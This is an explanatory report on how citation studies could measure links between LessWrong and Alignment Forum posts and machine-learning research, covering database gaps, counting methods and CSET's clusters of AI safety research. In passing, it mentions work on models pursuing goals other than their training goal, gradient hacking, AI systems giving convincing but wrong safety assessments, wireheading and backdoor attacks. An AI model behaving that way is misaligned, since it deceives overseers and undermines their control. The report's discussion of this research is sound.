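# Citations between alignment forums and machine-learning research: what the studies measure and what they show

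## The forums, the papers and what a citation study measures

LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are two linked websites where researchers publish and discuss work on AI alignment, which aims to make artificial intelligence act in accordance with human values. Much of this work has never appeared in a journal or at a conference. Machine-learning researchers also write about AI safety in conference papers, journal articles and preprints. A citation study uses the reference lists of these posts and papers to count or map the links between them, which is one way to find out how much they draw on each other.

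LessWrong is the older site. According to LessWrong's *A Brief History of LessWrong*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and others started a group blog called Overcoming Bias in 2006, and Yudkowsky moved to the new site in 2009. His daily essays, later known as the Sequences, attracted a large community interested in human rationality. "Rationalist" here refers to that community and the social circles around it. Yudkowsky also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Modern alignment research grew out of his work, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. Activity on LessWrong declined in 2015 and 2016. A team led by Oliver Habryka relaunched the site in 2017, and in 2021 that team became Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that still runs both forums.

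The Alignment Forum replaced a smaller site, the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *AI Alignment Forum* dates the beta to 10 July 2018 and the official launch to 29 October 2018. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, Habryka (2018) described a hub for technical research that would also make it easier for newcomers to get started. Newcomers could read everything but could not post freely. The Forum's 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!* puts the membership at about 50 to 100 people, who can post without review and promote other people's work to the site. Working on alignment professionally is not enough for membership; existing members have to be excited about the person's work. Since August 2021, non-members have been able to submit posts directly and receive a decision within three days.

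The two sites share a database, and every Alignment Forum post also appears automatically on LessWrong. Each of these posts therefore has two web addresses, and someone counting citations carelessly will count it as two documents. The sites also differ greatly in content. When Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected the field's writings for *Understanding AI alignment research*, they included 2,138 Alignment Forum posts as alignment research and used more than 28,000 LessWrong posts only as a baseline for comparison. The baseline has presumably become noisier since. Lightcone Infrastructure reported that the amount of new content on LessWrong more than tripled in 2025, and that much of it broke the site's policy on AI-generated text. The share of LessWrong posts that papers cite would therefore be nearly meaningless unless someone first picked out the posts that contain research.

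### Posts, preprints and conference papers

Here, a forum post is an article on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum that no journal or conference has peer-reviewed. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before or without peer review, usually on the arXiv server. A peer-reviewed conference paper is one that reviewers appointed by the conference have accepted. In machine learning, conferences matter more than journals.

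Readers judge posts by voting and commenting, and the Forum's founders offered this "distributed rating of quality" as a substitute for the journal system. *An Alignment Journal*, a 2026 plan for a peer-reviewed journal in the field, says that online distribution is extremely fast and that a few pieces attract deep scrutiny, but that all except the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. It also criticizes conferences, describing their reviewers as rushed and weakly motivated.

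Alignment researchers had reasons to use forum posts, preprints and conference papers. The main argument for posting was speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. The founders of the Alignment Forum also thought the field was too young to have settled methods, and wanted a place for ideas a researcher would raise with a colleague at a workshop. Preprints suited longer and more experimental work. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical research tended to go to the Forum and applied research to arXiv. Conference papers brought formal credit that a university or an outside reader would recognise, though some safety researchers outside academia told the AI professor David Krueger that they did not know how to write one.

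The same idea can thus exist as a post, a preprint and a conference paper, sometimes by the same person. A later author who cites it will often choose the most formal version. A search for forum addresses in reference lists then finds nothing, even if the idea was on LessWrong for its first year.

### The dispute over where AI safety comes from

These counting problems matter because people disagree about whether AI safety research still depends on ideas from effective altruism and the rationalist community, or has become an ordinary part of machine learning. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement whose adherents try to do as much good as possible by choosing tractable causes with large effects. The movement overlaps heavily with the rationalist community, and catastrophic risk from AI has become one of its chief concerns.

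Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, take the first view. They describe ideas from effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices) and the study of existential risk as "foundational" to the field. In their account, one community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and its members carry its ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

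In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that AI safety is a natural extension of existing safety engineering for aircraft, medicines and computer networks. They searched two large indexes of scholarly literature, added papers by following references from 11 influential ones, and screened 2,783 candidates down to 383. The words in the titles and abstracts, few of which sound typical of a rationalist forum, fell into four groups when mapped: human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward while keeping it within limits), supervised learning, and attacks on neural networks and defences against them.

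Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's search terms took in any word beginning with "robust", and the largest group of papers they found deals with noise and outliers in data. They did require each paper to state a need for safe AI, so the result isn't merely an artefact of the search. They also say that they left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they describe as central platforms for certain communities. Ahmed and colleagues made the opposite choice, describing one community with shared ideas and not examining parallel communities in depth. Each team found a lot of what its corpus, the set of documents or practices it chose to study, was likely to contain. Both could be right about their own material, but that would still leave open how much passes between the two literatures.

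In 2026 the dispute became political. In September, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that senior figures in the Trump administration had made effective altruism a target. They accused the movement of promoting AI "doom", while critics of the administration called the attack a distraction from public worry about AI, according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). The accusation also applies to safety research if that research is a branch of the movement, but mostly does not if it is ordinary engineering.

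We can't settle which community people belong to by asking them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, now denies any link to effective altruism, although eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) notes that he is considered a key figure in its early days. The essay *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. People who drop the label may still hold all the same ideas, and some who keep it may do work that any machine-learning department would recognise. Reference lists are appealing because they at least don't depend on what people want to be called.

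### Four documents

A small invented example is enough to define the relations that citation studies use. It has two papers and two forum posts:

| Document | Year | Authors | Cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 2018 | Ito | none of the others |
| Post B | 2019 | Okafor | A |
| Post C | 2021 | Okafor, Lind | A and B |
| Paper D | 2022 | Lind, Ruiz | A and B |

Direct citation is the simple case. D lists B among its references, so a citation link runs from D to B. The example has five such links.

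The co-citation strength of two documents is the number of later documents that cite both. C and D each cite both A and B, so A and B have a co-citation strength of 2. *Co‐citation in the scientific literature* (Small, 1973) introduced the measure. Bibliographic coupling, which goes back to *Bibliographic coupling between scientific papers* (Kessler, 1963), counts the references that two documents share. C and D share two, so their coupling strength is 2, although neither cites the other.

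The co-citation strength of two papers can change after they are published. If a fifth document appears in 2024 and cites both C and D, their co-citation strength rises from 0 to 1, while their coupling strength stays at 2 because their reference lists don't change. Eugene Garfield, the founder of the Science Citation Index, drew this contrast in *Mapping the Structure of Science* and counted it in favour of co-citation, which can follow a field as it shifts. However, co-citation leaves out recent papers that nobody has cited yet, as *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) points out. This is a significant drawback when studying a young, fast-growing literature.

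Neither measure shows what two documents have in common. Garfield describes an early map of the natural sciences, made from citations in the first quarter of 1972, in which biomedicine formed one huge cluster that did not break into smaller ones. Of the 31 documents with the highest co-citation rates in its densest part, 29 were about methods. Once the researchers removed the methods papers, 74 specialties emerged. Similarly, an alignment paper and one that isn't about alignment could end up close together because both cite the standard work on training a language model.

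A co-authorship network connects people instead of documents. Okafor and Lind wrote C together, and Lind and Ruiz wrote D, so the network has a line from Okafor to Lind and another from Lind to Ruiz. Ito is not connected to anyone. Only Lind links someone who writes posts to someone who has written only a paper. If the study includes papers but not posts, as a study built on a scholarly database normally would, it loses the line between Okafor and Lind, and Okafor is no longer connected to Ruiz.

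### Which way the links run

In the example, two links run from posts to papers (B to A and C to A), and one runs from a paper to a post (D to B). Either count can be large while the other is zero. If forum authors read machine-learning papers closely but no machine-learning author reads the forum, posts will cite many papers and papers will cite no posts.

A citation link points backwards in time, from the later work to the earlier one. If an idea moved from the forum into the machine-learning literature, the resulting link runs from a paper to a post. "Flow from the forum to the papers" can therefore mean either that ideas moved from posts into papers or that posts cited papers, so a reader has to check which of the two an author is counting.

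The result also depends on the denominator. In the example, half of the papers' references go to posts, two thirds of the posts' references go to papers, and half of the papers cite a post. With real documents, the share of papers' references that go to posts would differ from the share of papers that cite a post. If every paper had fifty references and exactly one went to a post, every paper would cite the forum, but posts would make up only 2% of the references.

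Some methods ignore which document cites which. Van Eck and Waltman (2017), in *Citation-based clustering of publications using CitNetExplorer and VOSviewer*, group publications by direct citation with a formula that gives the same result whether D cites B or B cites D. This is sensible for finding which documents belong to the same subject, but it means that a cluster containing both posts and papers is no evidence that the papers drew on the posts.

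### Citing, collaborating and coming first

People arguing about the origins of AI safety often conflate three questions: who cites whom, who works with whom, and whose ideas came first. Transformer describes researchers and funders who share offices, friends and donors, and warns that a few ideas can come to dominate the field's priorities. The outlet discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest of the donors it discusses. The warning may well be right, but inferring intellectual ties from social ones requires separate evidence. Garfield listed the relation between the intellectual and social structures of science among the open questions of his subject.

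The four documents show how the answers can differ. If D did not cite B, no paper would cite a post. Lind would still have worked with Okafor, who wrote B, and could have brought its idea into D without a reference. If the idea was already in Paper A, which B cites, then it came through the forum but originated in a paper, and counting references to B would credit the wrong literature.

Reference counts can show who cites whom if they count each direction separately. Clusters built from the same citations mostly show which documents share a subject. Co-authorship networks provide evidence of who works with whom, and affiliation and funding records show who employs and pays the authors.

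Priority is harder to establish, because it needs dated texts and some way of recognising the same idea in different words. Text maps, which place documents with similar wording near one another, can help by showing that a subject appeared on one platform before the other. But an earlier date doesn't establish intellectual dependence (that the later work would have been different, or would have come later, without the earlier one). Okafor and Ruiz might both have read Ito. Ruling that out requires going through drafts, acknowledgements and correspondence, or asking the people involved, one idea at a time.

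## How often machine-learning papers cite forum posts

There appears to be no published count, for any conference or year, of how often machine-learning papers cite posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. To produce one, someone would search the reference lists of every paper at a conference for the two forums' web addresses and report how many papers had a match. Several projects have produced numbers that readers could mistake for such a count.

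The study that comes closest to measuring this is *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 LessWrong post. Its authors used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. They classed 8.3% of the 2026 papers as AI safety. That figure measures what the papers are about, not which sources they cite. They mention forum posts and citation flow only as possible future work.

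LessWrong also has statistics on links between its own posts. When a user asked *Is there a place to find the most cited LW articles*, the answer was a one-off analysis from late 2023. A post can top such a list even if no paper has cited it.

The database in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* relies on citations, but it doesn't show how often machine-learning papers cite forum posts. Its author asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find safety papers, which produced about 350. The author then gathered some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those and had Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it confidently judged to be about safety. A post with no arXiv version rarely gets into a collection like this. The author acknowledges that blog posts are underrepresented and, when a reader asked about LessWrong, said they had found no good systematic way to add such posts.

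Similar counts have worked for other sites. In *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?*, Arrebola (2017) searched the citation database Scopus and found more than 800 articles and books that cited the London School of Economics blogs. He used software to collect the addresses of the posts, a method other researchers had tried on BBC news stories. The most cited blog had over 200 citations. A 2011 post about how academics use Twitter had six.

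Without the number of papers that could have cited an LSE blog, the figure of 800 doesn't show whether the habit is common or very rare. Arrebola also interviewed academics who had cited the blogs several times. Some called themselves only "sporadic readers", and most had found the posts through Twitter or word of mouth. Similarly, a machine-learning author who cites LessWrong may never have browsed the site. Academics at LSE cited the blogs more than academics at any other institution did, so a count for the forums should separate citations by outsiders from those by people citing their colleagues or themselves.

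### Why databases miss forum posts

Citation databases work best with documents that have a DOI, a permanent identifier that a publisher registers along with the title, authors and references. Forum posts generally have none, so a database has to match them by title or web address, which authors write inconsistently. In January 2023, a LessWrong user pointed out in *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* that neither site offered an easy way to export a reference, unlike the mathematics site MathOverflow. Anyone citing a post had to write the entry by hand.

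*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) cites Richard Ngo's post "Outer vs. inner misalignment: Three framings" but lists the author as "Alignment Forum". A search for Ngo's name would miss this citation, though a search for the web address would find it. Pseudonyms cause a similar problem, because one citing author may copy the username from a post while another may use the writer's real name.

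Google Scholar builds its index by crawling the web, and it picks up forum posts erratically. In a reply to the January 2023 post, the writer Gwern said he got his own website into Google Scholar by adding about ten hidden labels to each page, giving details such as the title, author and date. He wasn't sure which labels were necessary, and he still merges duplicate entries by hand. The EA Forum, a sister site for effective altruists, had similar problems. At one point a Google Scholar search found only about 48 of its pages, some under the wrong title.

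Citation counts differ between search engines even for famous papers. In late July 2023, Semantic Scholar listed 874 citations for the paper that introduced Meta's LLaMA model, and Google Scholar listed 710. The difference is 164, and probably only a handful of forum posts have ever been cited that many times.

OpenAlex, a free, downloadable database of about 271 million scholarly works, is particularly bad for counting citations to forum posts. Borrego and Urbano (2025) explain in *OpenAlex* that the database leaves out a paper's references to any document it doesn't index, so a paper that cites five unindexed forum posts looks the same as one that cites none. Scopus and Web of Science keep such references as secondary entries, which is presumably why Arrebola could find the LSE blogs.

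Borrego and Urbano describe an article with nine references, of which OpenAlex recorded five. The missing four were a book and three items from the US Department of Education. Like forum posts, government reports often sit on websites outside the system of journals and DOIs.

They also found that 64% of OpenAlex records show no references at all. Some of these records, such as library guides, may never have had any, so the figure isn't an error rate. A study they cite gives a fairer comparison, covering 16.8 million recent publications indexed by OpenAlex, Web of Science and Scopus. OpenAlex had 586 million references for them, Web of Science had 725 million and Scopus had 727 million, so OpenAlex was short by about a fifth. The shortfall is probably much worse for forum posts, because OpenAlex tends not to index that sort of document.

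Zhou, Liang and Acuna (2026), in *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata*, also found that OpenAlex is more likely to lack references for articles from less prestigious institutions, lower-impact journals and poorer countries. Among articles from the Global South that were below the median for both prestige and journal impact, 57% had no references in the database. Journal and institutional prestige explained most of the disparity. These figures are for journals and may not apply to machine-learning conferences. Still, a study that used OpenAlex to compare how often famous universities and little-known groups cite the forums could easily measure gaps in the database instead of differences in citation.

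OpenAlex also makes mistakes with the references it does keep. Schubert (2026), a user at Stockholm University, checked one record and found a reference missing and several others matched to more than one item. He suspected that the software too readily matches references to documents with DOIs, so a reference to a book can be linked to a review of the book. If he is right, a reference to a forum post could be linked to a preprint with the same title.

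*An analysis of the suitability of OpenAlex for bibliometric analyses* (2024) concluded that OpenAlex would have to extract references from the full text of papers, instead of relying on citation data that others make public, to catch up with Scopus. Anyone counting references to forum posts will also have to extract them from the full text.

### Posts that become preprints

Even a complete record of reference lists would miss some of what machine-learning papers take from the forums, because the most citable posts often have a second version that papers can cite instead. Since at least 2022, forum members have urged each other to put their research posts on arXiv. They argued that Google Scholar lists preprints properly and that citations to a preprint accumulate publicly. They also thought that an author writing for a machine-learning conference gains more credibility by citing an arXiv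 paper than by citing a forum post.

If people follow this advice, the posts that machine-learning authors most want to cite will no longer be cited as posts. The share of papers with a forum address in their references could then fall even while forum ideas were spreading. It could also fall because authors had lost interest in those ideas, and the address count alone would look the same in both cases.

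Turning a forum post into a paper takes a lot of work. "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law", a preprint about the ways a measure goes wrong once people optimise for it, grew out of a forum post by Scott Garrabrant. His co-author David Manheim estimated that extending and typesetting it took about a hundred hours, and reported 7 citations in the first year and 50 more after that. Issa Rice spent perhaps 20 hours writing another post and logged 89 hours turning it into a paper. Acceptance is not certain either. ArXiv rejected Neel Nanda's post on grokking, the sudden improvement of a neural network long after it has memorised its training data, and rejected it again after he had it typeset like a paper. Nanda and his colleagues did post a paper on the subject to arXiv in January 2023.

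The posts that reach arXiv therefore tend to be those whose authors had time to spare and whose subject could be presented as an ordinary paper. More speculative or informal posts remain on the forums and can only be cited as posts.

"Risks from Learned Optimization", by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, is an example of how this affects a count. It discusses the possibility that training produces a model which itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, and that this goal differs from the one the developers trained it on. The authors published it in 2019 as a sequence of five Alignment Forum posts and as an arXiv preprint, all within about a week. The preprint has one arXiv entry, but the five posts have ten addresses because each also appears on LessWrong, and the sequence has contents pages as well.

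Suppose that 100 papers cite the work, of which 90 cite only the preprint, 7 cite only a post and 3 cite both. A search for forum addresses finds 10 papers, while a search for any version finds all 100. Adding up the citations to each version gives 103, because three papers are counted twice.

Ten papers cite the forum, and a hundred cite work that appeared on it. Which of these first two numbers is right depends on the question. The larger one may overstate the forum's role here, because the authors wrote a paper and then serialised it in posts they presented as based on it. In the Goodhart case, the post came first and the paper grew out of it. A careful count would record which version came first, to avoid crediting the forum with starting work that it may only have hosted.

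Authors don't always cite the most formal version of a work. Some of Arrebola's interviewees had cited an LSE blog post when a journal article was available, either because the post was more detailed or because it had come out earlier. Something similar happens with Transformer Circuits, a website well known in its field, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish their papers. A former member of that team, commenting on the Claude-built database, said the arXiv versions have almost no citations. Researchers evidently cite the web pages instead, so a search for arXiv entries would miss most of the site's influence.

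### Why many researchers never convert their posts

Many forum posts never become papers. Transformer recounts that David Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish at machine-learning conferences. They told him that they didn't know how to write such papers, that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. This evidence is thin because Krueger was retelling a few conversations from memory in a 2023 post, and he called the retelling stylised.

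Krueger thought researchers who stayed out of journals and conferences were giving up a great deal. Strangers with useful expertise would never see their work, at a time when machine-learning researchers were becoming more interested in safety. He suggested that funders make their grants depend on legible output. He also wondered, admitting that this was cynical, whether staying out protects researchers from competition, since anyone who wants to enter the area has to talk to them. Other forum members found this implausible because anyone can follow a link and read a post.

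The better objection came from a researcher who works on alignment and neuroscience. He said that, for some people and projects, the time needed to get results into a conference would cut the amount of research they do by half or more. He expected good ideas to reach machine learning anyway, through academics who already care about the risks and outsiders who gradually learn the jargon. Manheim disagreed about the quality of the unpublished work. He thought reviewers would quickly reject some of it for duplicating work the writer had never heard of.

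Nobody in this argument had a citation count, and one might not have settled it. If ideas reach machine learning through a few well-connected academics, later papers will probably cite those academics' papers rather than the forum posts behind them. A low count would then be consistent with both Krueger's view that the work was going unread and his critic's view that it was reaching the field indirectly.

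### What forum references look like in practice

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing but wrong assessments of safety. Five of the preprint's 35 references are to LessWrong or the Alignment Forum.

Three of the five citations give Alignment Forum addresses and two give LessWrong addresses, so a search for either site alone would miss some. One is to a 2019 post by Hubinger on "gradient hacking", in which a model manipulates its own training. According to a note in the entry, the post coined the term. Another is to a "shortform" entry by Charlie Griffin, which is more like a long comment than an article. Under a definition of forum posts that excludes shortform entries, the count would be four.

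The preprint also shows how converting a forum post into a paper hides its origin. It cites the paper on Goodhart's law by its arXiv address, so a search for forum addresses would find the five posts but miss this paper. Ten references go to other blogs and personal websites, including those of Anthropic's alignment team, Redwood Research and Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic. Writers often cross-post essays from such sites to LessWrong, but a search for forum addresses would miss these references too unless it also compared titles.

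All five forum posts except Paul Christiano's have an author who also appears in the preprint's byline or acknowledgements. Geoffrey Irving, one of the preprint's four authors, co-wrote one of the posts. In the acknowledgements, the authors thank Griffin for substantial contributions, and Hubinger and Joshua Clymer, who wrote two of the other posts, for reviewing or discussing the work. These references are evidence that the preprint's authors found the posts useful, but weak evidence that forum posts reach people outside the forums' own community.

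*Mind the Gap!*, another recent preprint, cites Ngo's post on the Alignment Forum. Neither it nor the preprint by Bowkis and colleagues is part of any sample. Both are about AI safety, where forum references are most likely, so one in seven would be far too high an estimate for machine-learning papers in general.

### How to make the count

A sound count starts with a fixed set of papers, such as everything that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted in certain years. It also needs a definition of a forum post that states in advance how to treat shortform entries, comments and links in footnotes. Workshop papers and preprints should have separate totals because they go through lighter review or none, and their authors may feel freer to cite a blog.

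The next step is to get the full text. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) reports that, among papers indexed by Semantic Scholar, between 79% and 84% of those from these three conferences in 2022–2024 had an arXiv version. ArXiv usually has the authors' source files, which are easier for software to read than a PDF. For the rest, the PDFs on OpenReview, which handles reviewing for many such conferences, would be enough. These papers should be included because authors who don't post preprints may also be less inclined to cite forum posts.

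Software then has to extract the references, and scale is no longer an obstacle. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv and three other collections. All the papers from the three conferences since 2019 would contain roughly 3 million references, if their reference lists are about as long as those in recent NeurIPS papers.

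Matching the references to posts takes more care. The search should cover both forums, older versions of their addresses, and mirror sites that display the same posts. Long addresses often break across lines in a PDF, and software may then read only the first half. Every post has an identifier of 17 letters and digits in its address, which is the same on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, so matching on the identifier avoids counting a post twice. References without an address have to be matched by title, which will also pick up preprints that share a title with a post.

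A study should merge all versions of a work into one record that lists each version and its date. It can then report both the number of papers that cite a forum address and the number that cite any version of a work that first appeared as a forum post. The second number depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for earlier posts, since a paper may have a new title, new authors and much new material. It would be sensible to publish the list of matched posts and papers so that others can correct it.

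Last, people have to check every match by hand, along with a random sample of the papers without one to estimate how many citations the software missed. Checking also matters because Zhao and colleagues found a sharp rise in references to works that don't exist, which language models can invent. An untraceable forum post might be invented, or its author might have deleted it. False matches matter most among ordinary machine-learning papers. If one such paper in a thousand really cites a post and the software wrongly flags another one in a thousand, the count for that group doubles.

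### The share of papers and the share of references

*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) reports that NeurIPS papers had an average of 55.2 references in 2024. With reference lists this long, the share of papers that cite a forum post will usually be many times the share of references that are to posts.

The share of papers that cite a forum post rises with the length of their reference lists. Suppose, as an invented example, that each reference independently has a 0.1% chance of being to a forum post. A paper with *n* references has a probability of 1 − 0.999ⁿ of citing at least one. This is about 5% for a paper with 55 references and about 18% for a survey with 200, even though their authors are equally willing to cite the forums. A comparison between conference papers and long surveys should therefore use the share of references,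 or at least adjust for length. The share of papers is the better measure of how many papers cite the forums at all.

### What an overall rate would hide

An average over all machine-learning papers would mix two very different groups. Suppose that 10% of safety papers cite a forum post and 0.1% of other papers do. Both rates are invented. With safety papers at 8.3% of the total, 10,000 papers would divide like this:

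| Group | Papers | Invented rate | Papers citing a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 830 | 10% | 83 |
| Other papers | 9,170 | 0.1% | about 9 |
| All papers | 10,000 | about 0.9% | about 92 |

One safety paper in ten cites the forums, compared with one in a thousand other papers, and safety papers make up nine tenths of the papers that cite them. The overall rate is about 0.9% (0.083 × 10% + 0.917 × 0.1%), which on its own could wrongly suggest that machine learning ignores the forums.

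The overall rate can also rise without any change in citation habits. In 2019 only 0.3% of accepted papers were about safety, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. With the same invented rates, the overall rate for that year would be about 0.13%, and it would have grown sevenfold by 2026 purely because a larger share of papers were about safety. It would be wrong to conclude that machine-learning researchers had become more likely to cite LessWrong, but only separate rates for safety papers and other papers would show this.

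### How many papers to check

Checking a sample by hand is the obvious way to start. Suppose that someone picks 400 safety papers at random and finds that 20 of them, or 5%, cite a forum post. These numbers are invented too. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400}} \approx 0.021$$

so the margin is about 2 percentage points either way, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. That is good enough to rule out the idea that a third of safety papers cite the forums, or that practically none do.

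A sample of 400 papers is too small to follow a trend. If one sample gave 5% and a second sample of 400 from a later year gave 8%, the 3-point difference would have a margin of error of about 3.4 points and could be due to chance. Estimating a single 5% rate to within 1 point would take about 1,800 papers.

For non-safety machine-learning papers, a sample of 400 is far too small to estimate the rate. If the true rate were 0.1%, the sample would have a two-in-three chance of containing no forum references. Finding none would also be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.7%. In the example above, that higher rate would mean that non-safety papers made up over 40% of all papers citing a post, instead of a tenth. Only an automated search of many thousands of papers could distinguish between these rates.

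Forum citations in safety papers could be counted without sampling. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 2,328 safety papers in eight years of conferences and retrieved the full text of nearly all of them to look for affiliations and funders. Its code and data are public. Searching the same texts for forum addresses would be a small addition. The count would have no sampling error for that set of papers, but it could still be wrong because of missed or false matches, or because of the classifier, which identifies safety papers from the title and abstract alone.

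## Citation-based clusters of AI safety research

Nobody appears to have published a count of forum citations, but several groups have used citations to work out what the AI safety literature contains, how fast it is growing and who writes it. The largest effort is by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Its Map of Science uses an algorithm to sort hundreds of millions of publications into research clusters based on citation links or similar text. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) maintains the map and publishes statistics on AI safety research.

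### How CSET builds the map

The map draws on the Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of more than 280 million articles. ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus lists five sources: a commercial database called The Lens, the arXiv preprint server, Papers with Code, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. "Articles" include peer-reviewed publications, working papers and other works from journals, preprint servers and similar venues. The same paper often appears in several sources, so software merges records that share enough details, such as a title and a DOI.

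Forum posts don't fit that definition, though a few may have entered through one of the sources. References to them are also lost, as in OpenAlex, because ETO combines citation lists that each cover only citations between articles in the same source.

ETO then connects the articles in two ways. One network links articles that cite each other. The other links articles whose titles and abstracts have similar text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that those on similar subjects lie close together. After combining the two networks, ETO runs the Leiden algorithm, which looks for the grouping with the highest modularity. In its simplest form, modularity is

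$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

where *m* is the number of links in the network, *L_c* is the number of links inside cluster *c*, and *d_c* is the number of link ends attached to its members. The squared term is the share of links that would fall inside the cluster by chance. Suppose that a network has ten links and splits into two groups, with four links inside each group and two between them. Each group has ten link ends, so *Q* is 2 × (0.4 − 0.25) = 0.3. Putting everything into one cluster gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the algorithm would keep the two groups apart. Like the formula that van Eck and Waltman use, this one ignores which document cites which.

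The algorithm is partly random, so two runs can put the same article in different clusters. To deal with this, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the clusters, the team runs the algorithm five times and drops a citation link if the two articles end up together in fewer than three of the runs. They also set aside poorly connected articles and everything published in the previous 1,000 days. Then they run the algorithm again, break up clusters with fewer than 50 articles, and attach each leftover article to the cluster it is most strongly connected to. Articles that come out later join the cluster they cite most.

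ETO last rebuilt the clusters in 2025, so articles published after about the start of 2023 did not affect the cluster boundaries. Those articles include most of the research on the safety of large language models. Until the next rebuild, ETO assigns papers in a new line of work to older clusters, even if those papers mainly cite each other.

A layout algorithm places strongly connected clusters near each other on the map. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the map, exact distances would require thousands of dimensions, one for each cluster. The two-dimensional map is therefore an approximation, and two clusters that look close may have few citations between them. The layout also varies from run to run, so ETO generates several and keeps the one that differs least from the rest.

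CSET has changed both the corpus and the clusters over the years. The corpus used to include Web of Science, Dimensions, Microsoft Academic Graph and a large Chinese database, and it covered Chinese journals better than it does now. The biggest change to the clusters came in December 2025, when CSET began using text similarity as well as citations to form them. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that some of the old clusters mixed unrelated subjects because one article happened to cite another. The new clusters are more coherent, but two papers can now share a cluster when neither cites the other or any paper close to it. The new clusters also don't correspond one-to-one to the old ones. Comparing the safety clusters of 2021 with today's would mix changes in the research with changes in the method, and ETO advises against using the map to study how a field has evolved.

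### CSET's 2022 brief on three areas of safety

*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) used an early version of the map based only on citations. The first area, robustness, deals with AI systems that usually work well but fail in some circumstances. The second, interpretability, covers attempts to explain what happens inside a machine-learning model. The third is reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be, often from people, instead of having a programmer specify it.

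The search terms came from three documents: a DeepMind blog post, a list of research topics from the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and a literature review on the safety of artificial general intelligence. They include ordinary machine-learning vocabulary, such as "adversarial example", and terms common in forum discussion, such as "corrigibility" (whether an AI system lets people correct it) and "wireheading" (a system tampering with its own reward). The list omits "distributional shift" because authors use it in so many areas of machine learning.

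The search produced 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of the terms and at least half were about AI. Toner and Acharya read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13. They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13, and dropped clusters in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers in total:

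| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoor attacks | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine-learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models easier to interpret, especially neural networks | 3,521 | 86% |
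| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots learning from people and working with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning and human feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The estimates have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The brief's main text and appendix give different figures for the last two clusters, and rounding or a typo in the last digit can't explain the gap between 81% and 56%. Depending on which figures are right, the eight clusters held about 12,700 or 12,400 relevant papers.

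Adversarial examples are inputs altered to make a model fail. In a well-known early case, researchers changed a photo of a school bus in ways a person could not see, and a classifier labelled it an ostrich. The robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014. They began to grow around 2015, following the two papers that introduced the problem, and grew rapidly from around 2017. One of the two, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", already had more than 6,000 citations. American papers outnumbered Chinese ones, although both countries' output rose quickly between 2018 and 2020.

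In interpretability, the United States led, the European Union was close behind, and China was much further back. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 data protection law encouraged European work because it seemed to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The most cited paper, by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus (2014), presented a way to visualise what goes on inside an image classifier. It had more than twice as many citations as the second most cited paper.

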